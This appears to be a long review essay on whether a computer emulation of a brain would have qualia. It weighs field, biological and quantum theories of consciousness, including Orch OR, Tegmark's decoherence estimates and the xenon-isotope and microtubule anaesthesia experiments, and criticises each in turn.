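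His main evidence comes from fruit flies. In 2003, Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan found that when an object moved across a fly's view, electrical activity at 20 to 30 cycles a second increased if the object mattered to the fly, for example because of an earlier reward. This response was much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a 2020 experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, flies saw a large and a small object that flickered at different rates, so the researchers could tell from a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. Flies usually preferred the large one. After the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, the flies attended to it more, and the 20-to-30-cycle rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

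Godfrey-Smith also thinks these rhythms resemble experience. At any moment, a person's experience includes what they are attending to, other sensations in the background, bodily feelings and a mood, and each of these affects the whole. A widespread pattern of activity that every sense can disturb would naturally be affected as a whole in the same way.

The fly experiments link a rhythm to attention but don't show that the rhythm causes it, and attention isn't the same as experience. Block has objected that if large-scale rhythms were important to consciousness, flickering electric lights ought to disturb it noticeably, since they can affect the brain's rhythms. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

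On his view, an emulation needs physical counterparts of both kinds of activity. It might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as a brain, but it must physically have diffuse patterns of activity that its senses can disturb. A computer that only calculates what such patterns would do doesn't qualify. The evidence from flies supports including the rhythms in a model. The further claim that the rhythms must be physically present rests on their resemblance to experience, which is suggestive, but a pattern of stored values could also resemble experience in that way.

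### Small differences that build up

Godfrey-Smith objects to Chalmers's replacement arguments on grounds that don't depend on his own theory. Developing Cao's doubts about functional duplicates, he argues that the idea of a perfect duplicate in another material makes no sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. A chip that takes a millisecond longer than the neuron it replaced does the same thing at a coarse grain but not at a finer one. Such differences accumulate as surgeons replace more neurons, so Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to assume that experience stays the same.

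Chalmers replied that a chip only needs to stay within a neuron's natural variation. Godfrey-Smith answered that this compares only single operations, and that small differences can compound over time as neurons keep changing how they respond.

Timing errors compound more seriously when they are consistent than when they are random. Suppose a signal passes through 20 chips in a row. If each chip is a millisecond late, the signal arrives 20 milliseconds late. If each is typically off by a millisecond but is early as often as late, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically √20, or about 4.5, milliseconds. Real neurons have random errors too, so engineers wouldn't have to reproduce each neuron's exact timing. They would have to remove consistent errors from the chips and make the chips change with use as neurons do.

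If the remaining differences grew large, the person's behaviour would change and Chalmers's argument wouldn't apply. If they stayed as small as the day-to-day differences in an ordinary brain, it is hard to see why they would stop the person from experiencing an apple's colour. But Godfrey-Smith shows that "the same organisation" always means the same at some level of detail. A defender of replacement therefore has to argue that a small change in organisation makes only a small change in experience. Kanai and Ma made this assumption explicit in their inequality.

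### Seth and the needs of living things

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its predictions when they fail. It does the same for signals from inside the body, because it has to keep things like heartbeat and blood chemistry within limits the organism can survive. In his view, emotion and the basic feeling of being alive come from this regulation, which he considers continuous with the metabolism by which each cell maintains itself.

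An emulation that models metabolism doesn't have this need to survive. Suppose it includes a number for the glucose available to each cell. If the number falls to zero, the modelled neurons stop firing, but the computer keeps running because its power supply doesn't depend on the modelled glucose. To meet Seth's condition, the emulation would need parts that actually maintained themselves and broke down if regulation failed. Seth doesn't insist that these parts contain carbon, and *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* classes his position as "substrate flexibility", between functionalism and the strictest biological views.

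It is easier to show that bodily regulation affects experience than to show that qualia require it. Hunger, breathlessness and low blood sugar all change how a person feels, but they also change what neurons do. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still do a similar job, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Machines already do some of the body's regulation, and a patient can be awake and talking while a machine supplies oxygen to their blood. Seth can reply that the patient's neurons are still metabolising, but this moves the requirement from regulation of the body to something inside the cells, which needs a separate argument.

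In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts that biology matters but rejects Seth's use of prediction to explain why. In the ambitious form of the predictive theory, everything an organism does serves to reduce surprise in its sensory input. A male funnel-web spider could avoid surprises by staying in his den, but he has to leave it to find a mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they chose the right moment, so success can't make their later sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception serves action rather than the reverse. If he is right, prediction may still explain much of perception, but it doesn't provide the link Seth wants between staying alive and having experiences.

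Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could support consciousness. Both objections allow that an emulation with the right properties could be conscious, but neither shows that an ordinary computer running a model of the brain would have those properties.

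*Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) summarises a related proposal that the brain computes, but in its own way. On this view, the brain mixes discrete events with continuous changes, its energy supply shapes its processing, and it has no separate software. A detailed enough model can imitate much of this. Someone who thinks the imitation would lack qualia has to explain why the absence of a clean division between software and hardware matters to experience, and not just to engineering.

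### Block on chemical and electrical signals

Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the mechanism that carries it out. For example, glass and cast iron are both fragile, but glass breaks because of its disordered molecular structure and iron because of tiny cracks. Functionalists identify consciousness with a role. Block thinks it may depend on the realiser, though he told Carroll that he lacks strong evidence and finds the two views equally plausible.

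Block's main candidate is the way nervous systems alternate between electrical and chemical signals. An electrical pulse travels along a neuron and triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, which changes the voltage of the next neuron. Block contrasts this with comb jellies, one of the oldest branches of the animal family tree, whose nervous systems are almost entirely electrical. The animals that people think could plausibly be conscious all evolved electrochemical nervous systems.

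This could be because chemical synapses, as Godfrey-Smith points out, make it easier for an animal to rewire its nervous system as it learns, whereas a network of direct electrical connections would be fast but perhaps hard to modify. Animals that learn more would then have chemical synapses whether or not chemistry had anything to do with qualia. He also can't see why alternating between two kinds of signal should help explain experience.

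The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has asked Block for a mechanism, and *Does consciousness require biology?* also complains that one is missing. Chemical synapses allow one neuron to inhibit another, but some electrical synapses do that too. The post also argues that any realiser has a role at a finer grain. For example, the release of transmitter realises a signal between neurons, but it can also be described by its own causes and effects. The dispute would then be about which grain matters. Block answers that looking at finer and finer grains eventually reveals processes that aren't computational.

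Block doesn't think the material itself is essential. Neurons use ions such as potassium and calcium, but he says that other ions, or perhaps something made of silicon, might work if the mechanism were similar. So an emulation would have to include a real alternation between two physical kinds of signal. Changing numbers in a computer's memory wouldn't count, because no charge would cross a membrane and no chemical would spread across a gap. But once Block allows the ions to vary, he has to explain which similarities between mechanisms preserve qualia, and so far nobody can.

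### The electromagnetic field

When ions move across a neuron's membrane, they change the electric field around it. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden thinks consciousness is located in this field. His *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020) argues that neurons and computers combine information only over time. A neuron receives many signals and later produces one output that depends on them, but the information is never all in one place. In a field, contributions from many neurons add together at every point in space, so McFadden thinks only a field can physically unite information.

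McFadden uses this to explain why conscious perception often goes with neurons firing in step. If a thousand neurons each contribute one unit to the field at random moments, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total is √1,000, or about 32 units. If they fire together, the total is 1,000. Synchrony therefore makes the group's contribution to the field about thirty times as strong without any neuron firing more often. He adds that the field also influences neurons, and that this is how a conscious experience can lead someone to speak or act.

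On this theory, an emulation would need a real field with the right pattern to have qualia, and the field would have to affect the emulation's parts. The electric fields inside an ordinary computer don't meet the second condition, because engineers design its circuits so that stray fields don't affect the results.

A 1951 experiment counts against a simple version of the electric-field view, on which the look of a shape depends on the exact form of the field across the visual cortex. Karl Lashley and colleagues placed gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and gold pins in another's to distort the flow of current. Both monkeys could still tell apart shapes they had learned. The researchers were testing an earlier field theory of perception, and the metal would have left much of the field in place. But if the simple version were right, one would expect such crude interference to cause some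 trouble.

### Whether only a field could bind an experience

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Alfredo Parra also favour field theories, because of the binding problem: the question of what makes features processed in different parts of the brain belong to a single experience. Someone watching a basketball game, for example, sees the ball's colour, shape and movement as belonging to one object and hears the crowd at the same time, even though different groups of neurons process these features.

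One suggestion is that a further neuron fires for each combination of features. With 20 colours, 50 shapes, 8 directions of movement and 100 positions, that would already take 800,000 neurons, and each new kind of feature multiplies the number. Another is that neurons representing the same object fire in synchrony. But two neurons that fire together are still two neurons, and Parra and Gómez-Emilsson think that calling them a unit is just an observer's way of grouping them. A field, by contrast, is a single physical thing that extends through space. They conclude that it is a much better candidate for the basis of a unified experience. (Others look to quantum entanglement for the same kind of unity.)

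The electromagnetic field also extends beyond the skull, so the argument needs a reason why different people's experiences don't merge. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy suggest that the field's topology (the features of its shape that survive stretching and bending) may divide it into pockets with real boundaries. Each pocket would be a separate subject. Nobody has yet found pockets in a human brain that appear and disappear along with consciousness.

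The argument also assumes that a unified experience must have a single object as its physical basis, which doesn't follow. A sentence can express one thought although its letters are separate marks, and a functionalist can say that features are bound if the person can use them together, for example to catch the red ball and not the blue one. Parra would say that this explains the ability but not the felt unity. That is true, but pointing to a field doesn't explain the felt unity either, unless there is some reason to think that being one field feels like being one subject.

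Split-brain patients are a further difficulty for field theories. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two hemispheres. Afterwards, the patient usually can't say whether a picture on the far left matches one on the far right, even though the brain's electric field still passes between the hemispheres. A field theorist can reply that the field weakens too quickly with distance to unite them. But the areas for vision and hearing within one hemisphere are also several centimetres apart, and people experience sights and sounds together.

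### Experiments on neighbouring neurons

In ephaptic coupling, a neuron's electric field influences its neighbours without using synapses. For a long time, most neuroscientists thought the effect was too weak to matter.

In 2010 Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick measured electric fields of about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre in the cortex of living ferrets. They then applied weak fields to slices of ferret cortex that were producing slow waves of activity. A field of 0.5 millivolts per millimetre was enough to influence the rhythm of the waves. When they applied a field based on the slice's own activity, the waves became stronger or weaker depending on the field's direction.

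In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues studied how electric fields affect single neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage inside a neuron's cell body by less than half a millivolt. A resting neuron typically needs a change of more than ten millivolts to fire, so the field alone wouldn't trigger one. But the neurons tended to fire in time with the field, especially when it varied more slowly than eight times a second. Even a small change in voltage can shift when a neuron fires. If the voltage is rising towards the neuron's threshold by 0.1 millivolts every millisecond, an extra half a millivolt makes it fire five milliseconds earlier.

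Dominique Durand's laboratory found a more dramatic effect in the hippocampus of mice. In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues described slow waves that kept travelling through a slice after drugs had blocked its synapses. The waves crossed a complete cut when the two cut faces were close together, but stopped when the researchers moved the pieces a fraction of a millimetre apart. In a related experiment that year, Rajat Shivacharan and colleagues found that drug-induced epileptic activity also crossed a cut, and that an artificial field that cancelled the natural one could stop the activity from spreading. The same laboratory had earlier measured the fields at 2.5 to 5 millivolts per millimetre.

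These results make it likely that electric fields sometimes affect when neurons fire, but they don't show how much fields contribute in an awake person. Neurons in the hippocampus are packed tightly and point the same way, so their fields add up unusually well, and the researchers used drugs to produce large waves of activity. The effect may be much smaller in ordinary vision, where many neurons in the cortex fire out of step. Researchers could find out by testing whether a model of visual cortex predicts firing better when it includes the field.

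None of these experiments measured experience, and fields might affect experience only by changing how neurons fire, as NMDA receptors might. Ephaptic coupling therefore supports the claim that an emulation should account for fields, but it does not directly support McFadden's claim that the field is conscious.

### Parra's argument from speed

Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, thinks that fields undermine Chalmers's replacement argument in another way. The physical medium of a computation affects its speed, and the brain's field may process information almost instantly. Parra compares an artificial neuron to a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds instead of milliseconds, so it isn't equivalent to a car that brakes in time. He has also used the example of a glass lens, which can break an image down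 into spatial frequencies in less than a nanosecond because light from every part of the image contributes to every point of the result at once. A computer takes much longer to get the same result.

Parra is right about the simplest chips, which only receive and send digital pulses. They don't respond to the electric field or contribute to it, so living neurons next to them would lose a real influence. To replace a neuron fully, a chip would have to sense the local field and pass currents into the surrounding tissue. Chalmers's thought experiment allows for this, since it requires the chip to reproduce every effect that matters to the organisation, but nobody has built such a chip.

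The field's speed is a weaker reason for thinking that emulating it is impossible. A change in the field crosses the brain much faster than any nerve signal, but neurons typically take several milliseconds to respond because their membranes take time to charge. A processor that performs a billion steps a second can perform ten million in ten milliseconds. In the experiments on mouse hippocampus, the waves that the field carried from cell to cell moved at about 0.1 metres per second, while insulated nerve fibres carry signals at least a hundred times faster.

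Nor does a model have to follow the field's spread at the speed of light. At the frequencies of brain activity, researchers can treat the field at any moment as depending only on the currents at that moment. If a current I flows out of a point into tissue with conductivity σ, the electric field at distance r from it is

E = I / (4πσr²)

The model adds up the contributions from all the currents, taking their directions into account. With a typical conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, a current of one nanoampere produces a field of about 0.1 millivolts per millimetre at a distance of 50 micrometres. Reaching the strength that Fröhlich and McCormick measured would take at least twenty such currents at that distance, with their fields all pointing the same way. The real total is harder to work out, because current that leaves one part of a neuron enters another, and the two contributions partly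 cancel.

For a hundred billion neurons, calculating every neuron's effect on every other would involve about 10²² pairs at each step. Standard methods group distant sources together, which makes the amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of neurons. An emulation would still need more computation, perhaps considerably more, but of the same kind that adding dendrites or ion channels would require.

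Speed matters even less if the emulation's whole world is simulated too. Parra's car is dangerous because the pedestrian keeps moving while the computer is calculating. If the pedestrian is part of the simulation, the pedestrian slows down with the computer, and the car brakes at the right point. Parra accepts that one might care only about the relative timing of events, but replies that a detailed enough simulation of interacting fields could take longer than the age of the universe. That may be true of a simulation that leaves nothing out, but it isn't true of one that models the field only as finely as neurons respond to it. Parra has to show that such a simulation is too coarse.

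### A modelled field and a real one

Mitchell Porter, a physicist sympathetic to Parra's view of consciousness, replied to him that extra processes inside a neuron only require a finer-grained simulation and don't challenge the computational theory of mind.

Parra responds that consciousness is a thing, not a process, so a model that abstracts from its deepest physical level leaves out consciousness itself. This argument doesn't depend on speed or on what neurons do. One can calculate everything about a laser beam, for example, but only a laser produces one. Likewise, a computer that stores the strength of the field at every point in the visual cortex contains a list of numbers, not the field itself. Fekete reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that a digital simulation of a network of neurons matches the real network only partly and can't realise some fundamental properties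 of experience.

The rejoinder is correct that a modelled field lacks whatever properties depend on being a field, such as the power to push a charged particle. But it leaves open whether qualia are among those properties, which is the question Searle's storm raised. Someone who already believes they are will expect the emulation to lack qualia, while someone who thinks experience is more like calculation won't.

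McFadden's version faces a particular difficulty because it holds that the conscious field influences neurons and so helps to produce what people say about their experience. A model can reproduce that influence with numbers. The emulation would then say that the apple looks vivid for the same reasons as the original person, except that stored values would replace the field at every step. If the emulation had no qualia, the field's being conscious would have made no difference to what it contributed, beyond the physical effects that the numbers copied. That is possible, but it removes much of the advantage of a theory on which consciousness has effects.

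To satisfy the field theorists, an engineer could build hardware that produced a real field, with the same strength and pattern as the one in the person's brain, and let it act on the artificial neurons. The field would have to be in one place, so an emulation spread over a building full of servers wouldn't qualify. Parra's view makes even this design harder to assess, because he is inclined to think that the fundamental fields of physics are fields of qualia. An ordinary computer also has these fields, so its circuits would already involve qualia of some kind. On his view, the computer would lack the binding that makes them one subject's experience, and there is no reason to expect the scattered qualia of its circuits to resemble the red of the apple it was modelling.

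## Would leaving out quantum effects matter?

An emulation could model the brain's chemistry and electric field and still leave out quantum effects. Most models of neurons use classical physics, in which an ion is either inside a cell or outside it. In quantum mechanics, it can also be in a superposition, a combination of both states that can have effects neither would have alone. These effects, called interference, disappear when the ion interacts with its surroundings. This loss is called decoherence, and it usually happens extremely fast in warm, wet tissue.

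### Senses in which a brain might be quantum

Someone who says that the brain is a quantum system could mean any of these things:

1. Quantum mechanics underlies all chemistry, including the brain's.
2. Some quantum property, such as the spin of an atomic nucleus, changes how neurons behave.
3. Experience consists in a quantum state, so nothing without that state has the experience.

Parra thinks the point about chemistry is already enough. He argues that quantum mechanics underlies everything in the brain, so it must help cause what the brain does, and that anyone who ignores this when discussing functional equivalence is assuming the answer.

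A classical model can account for quantum effects without simulating them. An ion channel opens when its protein changes shape, and quantum mechanics determines how easily that happens. If researchers find that a channel opens 100 times a second at a certain voltage, the model can use that number without representing electrons. This works as long as nothing else about the channel's quantum state helps to predict when it will open next. Transistors also depend on quantum mechanics, and programmers can ignore it for the same reason.

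If nuclear spin changes how neurons behave, the simulated neurons in a model that omits it may fire at the wrong times. Engineers could then correct the rates or add spin as a variable. A model could get all the firing right and still lack qualia only if experience consists in a quantum state.

### Simulating quantum effects on an ordinary computer

Engineers could also include quantum effects by calculating them. To describe a unit with two states, 0 and 1, a computer stores a number called an amplitude for each state. The squared size of each amplitude gives the probability of finding the unit in that state.

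Two such units have four joint states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each needs its own amplitude. Suppose 00 and 11 each have an amplitude of 1/√2 and the others have zero. The units will then always match, although neither has a definite state of its own. Physicists call such units entangled. Because of entanglement, the computer generally can't store the units separately, and every added unit doubles the number of amplitudes.

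Fifty units need 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At 16 bytes each, that is about 18 million gigabytes. Three hundred units need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

That is the worst case. Three hundred unentangled units need only 600 amplitudes, and when decoherence is fast, ordinary probabilities are usually enough. The computation required therefore depends on how large an entangled state the brain maintains, and on whether that state affects firing. Quantum mechanics predicts probabilities, so a simulation with a random number generator can produce each outcome as often as the real system does. A quantum influence on firing therefore doesn't rule out a classical emulation in principle, though it could make one infeasible in practice.

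### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), the best-known theory in which experience depends on a quantum state. It concerns microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and move supplies around. Microtubules are made of a protein called tubulin, and Penrose and Hameroff suggest that many tubulin molecules can share one superposition, in which each is in two slightly different positions at once.

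In Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time, so a mass in two positions would involve two different curvatures. Penrose thinks nature can't sustain this indefinitely. On his view, the superposition collapses into one of its states by itself, without any outside disturbance, after a time

t = ħ/E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the separation between the two positions. The more tubulins take part, the larger E_G is and the sooner collapse occurs. Each collapse is, or produces, a moment of experience.

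*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the following figures. Penrose and Hameroff first set t at 25 milliseconds, to match brain rhythms of 40 cycles a second. E_G is then about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, a trillion times smaller than the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Reaching that E_G takes about 20 billion tubulins. If a brain has 10¹⁹ tubulins and 10¹¹ neurons, that is all the tubulin in 200 neurons, or a tenth of the tubulin in 2,000.

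In 2014, after reports of much faster vibrations in microtubules, Penrose and Hameroff also considered a t of 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition then needs to last far less time, but it must include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, the number in ten million neurons. Visual experience changes much more slowly than ten million times a second, so they suggested that slightly different vibrations combine to produce slower beats, as two nearly matching musical notes do.

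Penrose came to this theory through an argument about mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see such a statement is true, so their understanding can't consist in following rules. He therefore looked for a physical process that no computer could reproduce. The usual objection is that mathematicians know the statement is true only if they know the rules are consistent, and they may not know this about whatever rules their own brains follow.

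If Penrose is right, a classical emulation would eventually behave differently from the person it copied, so it would fail as a functional emulation.

The theory also doesn't explain particular qualia. Ma and Wang ask which collapses correspond to the redness of red, and find no rule in the theory for deciding. Someone could know everything about the tubulins in a person's visual cortex and still be unable to work out how the apple looks to that person.

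### How long a superposition could last

Hameroff admitted in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?* (1998) that living cells seem too warm and wet for delicate quantum states. Tegmark estimated how long such states could survive in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999).

He began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each of those ions is both inside and outside the cell, in places roughly 10 nanometres apart. A water molecule or another ion that collides with one of them has a quantum wavelength of only about 0.03 nanometres, so the collision affects it differently depending on where the sodium ion is. A single collision is therefore enough to destroy the superposition. This takes about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for one ion. For a million ions it takes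 about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, because a collision with any of them is enough, and that is far shorter than the thousandth of a second or so that a neuron needs to fire.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the pattern of electric charge, which might travel along the tube and carry information. He ignored collisions and calculated only the electrical effect of the nearest ion. Up to a numerical factor, his formula for the decoherence time is

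τ = a³√(mkT) / (Ngq²s)

where a is the distance to that ion, m is its mass, kT is the thermal energy, N is the number of unit charges in the superposition, q is one unit of charge, g is the constant in the law of electrical force, and s is the distance between the two superposed positions. With a and s both close to the width of the tube and N about 1,000, the result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The kink takes millions of times longer to travel along even a short microtubule.

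In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. In Orch OR, each tubulin's two positions are only about 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, roughly the width of an atomic nucleus, so the superposition affects nearby ions much less. With this separation, Tegmark's formula gives a superposition that lasts about 24 million times longer, around a microsecond. After further changes, including treating tubulin as having separated positive and negative charges instead of a net charge, they calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

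The correction is fair, because Tegmark's kink isn't what Penrose and Hameroff described. But the new times are still 250 to 2,500 times too short for the original 25 milliseconds. To close the gap, Hagan and his co-authors suggested that ordered water and layers of charged particles might shield the microtubules, and that the arrangement of tubulins might correct errors. The later figure of 10⁻⁷ seconds fits within their estimate, but it requires 10¹⁵ tubulins to stay in one joint state, and superpositions generally decohere faster when more particles share them.

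They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula gives longer decoherence times at higher temperatures, the opposite of what one would expect, and took this as a sign that its foundations were wrong. The formula behaves this way because Tegmark, to be cautious, gave the nearby ion the smallest uncertainty in position that quantum mechanics allows, and this minimum shrinks as the temperature rises. A larger uncertainty would make decoherence faster, so his assumption favours his opponents.

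The neuroscientist Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, objects that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, although living cells constantly use energy. A steady supply of energy can create orderly vibrations in a warm system, much as it does in a laser. However, Wiest also cites a later calculation based on this idea, which found that a brain at body temperature is too cold to support useful quantum states, though he notes that it modelled simple chains of molecules rather than tubes.

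Experiments have found some quantum behaviour in microtubules outside the body. Ma and Wang describe one in which ultraviolet light excited tryptophan, a component of tubulin. The energy moved about 6.6 nanometres along the microtubule and lasted around 10⁻⁸ seconds, and anaesthetics reduced the distance. In another, tens of thousands of tryptophans emitted light cooperatively (superradiance). These results make it more plausible that warm proteins can show some collective quantum effects. But how long an excitation lasts isn't the same as how long a superposition lasts, and neither experiment put whole tubulins in two positions at once or detected a gravitational collapse.

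### Decoherence and other quantum theories

Tegmark thought his conclusion applied to any quantum theory of consciousness. Even a well-shielded part of the brain would have to communicate with neurons to affect what a person perceives, and the neurons would make it decohere. This argument counts against a quantum state that stays coherent while constantly exchanging information with neurons. But a quantum computer also loses its superposition when someone reads the answer, and by then it has finished the computation. A shielded system in the brain could in principle compute this way between exchanges with neurons.

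In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber reject parts of both Tegmark's argument and the reply to it. They conclude that Penrose and Hameroff's model is incompatible with decoherence, but that a quantum theory of the brain could still work if decoherence replaced gravitational collapse.

The physicist Henry Stapp's theory doesn't need superpositions to survive for long. He argues that the pattern of activity a brain settles into can depend on a few synapses, whose behavior can depend on the positions of a few calcium ions. Those positions might be in superposition, so the whole brain should evolve into a superposition of many possible patterns. Stapp says in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that decoherence plays a constructive part in his theory and doesn't affect the process by which he thinks thoughts influence the brain.

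If the calcium ions behave randomly, an emulation can use random numbers in their place. But if a person's thoughts influence the outcome, as Stapp believes, a model with ordinary random numbers might get the pattern of firing wrong. His theory could then be tested by looking for brain activity that differs from what the best model of the cells predicts.

### Xenon and nuclear spin

Parra cites an experiment on xenon as proof that quantum properties affect the brain on a large scale. Xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, yet it works as an anaesthetic. It has several isotopes, forms of an element whose nuclei have different numbers of neutrons. In some isotopes the nucleus has spin, a quantum property that makes it slightly magnetic. Isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

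In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li and colleagues divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different xenon isotope, together with 0.5 per cent isoflurane, a common anaesthetic. They measured the concentration of xenon at which half of the mice could no longer turn themselves upright. It was 15 and 16 per cent for the two isotopes without nuclear spin, and 22 and 23 per cent for the two with spin, so the mice needed nearly 50 per cent more xenon when the isotope had spin.

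The isotopes with spin, xenon-129 and xenon-131, are also the two lighter ones, but mass is an unlikely explanation. The mice needed much more xenon-131 than xenon-132, although the two differ in mass by less than one per cent. They needed almost the same amount of xenon-129 as xenon-131, although those two differ in mass by more. Li and colleagues also calculated that the electron clouds of all four isotopes are equally easy to distort, a property that usually affects how strongly an anaesthetic binds. They suggested that xenon nuclei with spin might take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract the gas's anaesthetic effect.

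The method made the result sensitive to small errors in the isoflurane dose. Li and colleagues estimated that spinless xenon-132 would need a concentration of 70 per cent to work alone. If the two gases' effects are additive, the 15 per cent that the mice breathed supplied only about a fifth of the anaesthesia, and the isoflurane supplied the rest. A group that received 0.44 per cent isoflurane instead of 0.50 would have needed about 22 per cent xenon instead of 15, a difference as large as the whole reported effect of spin. The results for the two isotopes with spin agreed closely, as did those for the two without, which makes a chance error less likely, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to control the isoflurane precisely.

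The effects of xenon and isoflurane may not simply add, either. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, point out that both gases act at the same site on the NMDA receptor. One or two xenon atoms might keep isoflurane out of the site but leave room for glycine, which the receptor needs to work. A little xenon could then weaken isoflurane's effect.

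### Explanations of the xenon result

If nuclear spin does affect xenon's potency, it might do so by changing an ordinary chemical process. One proposal involves radical pairs, in which two electrons on different molecules have linked spins. The pair alternates between a state in which the spins cancel and one in which they don't, and its state affects which chemical products form. A nearby magnetic nucleus alters the timing of these changes, so xenon with nuclear spin could change how much of each product forms. Researchers have suggested that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through a similar mechanism.

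Wang and Ozturk raise several objections to this. In the proposed magnetic sense, light creates the radical pairs, but the inside of the brain is dark. Other chemical reactions might create them, but nobody has found any in the places where anaesthetics bind. It is also unclear how changing the products of radical pairs would make an animal unconscious. Wang and Ozturk also object that the brain couldn't sustain large-scale entanglement, but that objection seems misplaced because a radical pair needs only two linked electrons.

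Wang and Ozturk base their own explanation on the fact that many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they have left- and right-handed forms. Living things mostly use only one form of each. Electrons with one direction of spin pass through chiral molecules more easily than electrons with the other, even at room temperature. Wang and Ozturk suggest that xenon's nuclear spin interacts with electron spin, so a chiral barrier could sort xenon atoms in the same way.

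In their model, xenon moves between an outer region, such as the blood, and an inner region where it acts. Spinless xenon enters the inner region at a rate of 0.20 per second and leaves at 0.175. Atoms with the favoured spin enter at 2.55 times the rate of spinless xenon and leave at its exit rate divided by 2.55, and the reverse holds for atoms with the opposite spin.

Favoured atoms therefore enter quickly at first, at about 0.51 per second, and soon become scarce outside, where spins take about ten seconds to even out. Inside, spins even out in about one second, so many of the atoms that entered easily flip and leave easily. In the end there is less xenon inside than there would be without spin, and the dose needed for anaesthesia rises by about half, as it did in the mice.

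This needs no coherence across the brain, but the agreement with the experiment is weak evidence for it, because Wang and Ozturk chose some of the numbers to fit the observed response. The effect nearly disappears if the energy difference between the two spin directions is less than half of what they assumed. They took that value from experiments on chiral molecules and electron spin, and nuclear spins usually interact with their surroundings far more weakly. In the model, atoms also repeatedly enter in one spin state, flip, leave in the other and flip back. This cycle needs a constant supply of energy, which the model doesn't include.

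It does suggest simple tests. Researchers could expose oil to a natural mixture of xenon isotopes and check whether the oil absorbs more of the spinless ones, or measure how strongly each pure isotope blocks NMDA receptors. Wang and Ozturk stress that any explanation, including theirs, depends on whether others can reproduce the result in mice.

An experiment with calcium, however, is evidence against a role for nuclear spin. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that clusters of calcium and phosphate protect the spins of phosphorus nuclei, and that entangled clusters in different neurons could trigger the release of transmitter at the same time. Calcium nuclei with spin should disturb this process. Ma and Wang describe a study in which lowering the calcium in mice's brains deepened anaesthesia and adding calcium reversed the effect. Calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, worked no differently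 from calcium-40, which doesn't.

Even if the xenon effect is real, spin may only change how much gas reaches a receptor. An emulation could represent this by adjusting one rate. Researchers also use the loss of a mouse's reflex to turn over as a stand-in for loss of consciousness, but the test doesn't measure what the mouse experiences.

### Microtubules and anaesthesia

If Orch OR is correct, anaesthetics should cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules, and a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay it. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in Wiest's laboratory in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took before each rat failed to get up within 30 seconds of being turned on its back. After an injection of the stabiliser epothilone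 B, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer, and seven of the eight took longer than they had without it. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

However, every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the increase might have come from repeated exposure to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that growing tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. They thought even that was probably an overestimate, because during the control sessions the rats had, if anything, begun to lose the reflex slightly faster.

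Their own data leave more room for doubt. Four other rats that never received epothilone also took 69 seconds longer by the end of about 70 days of sessions. After a 41-day break, their times rose by a further 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after the injection. When Khan and colleagues left out eight unusual measurements, the plausible range for the drug's effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, mostly below the 40 seconds they had allowed for tolerance. A better test would give half the rats the drug and the other half a dummy injection on the same schedule.

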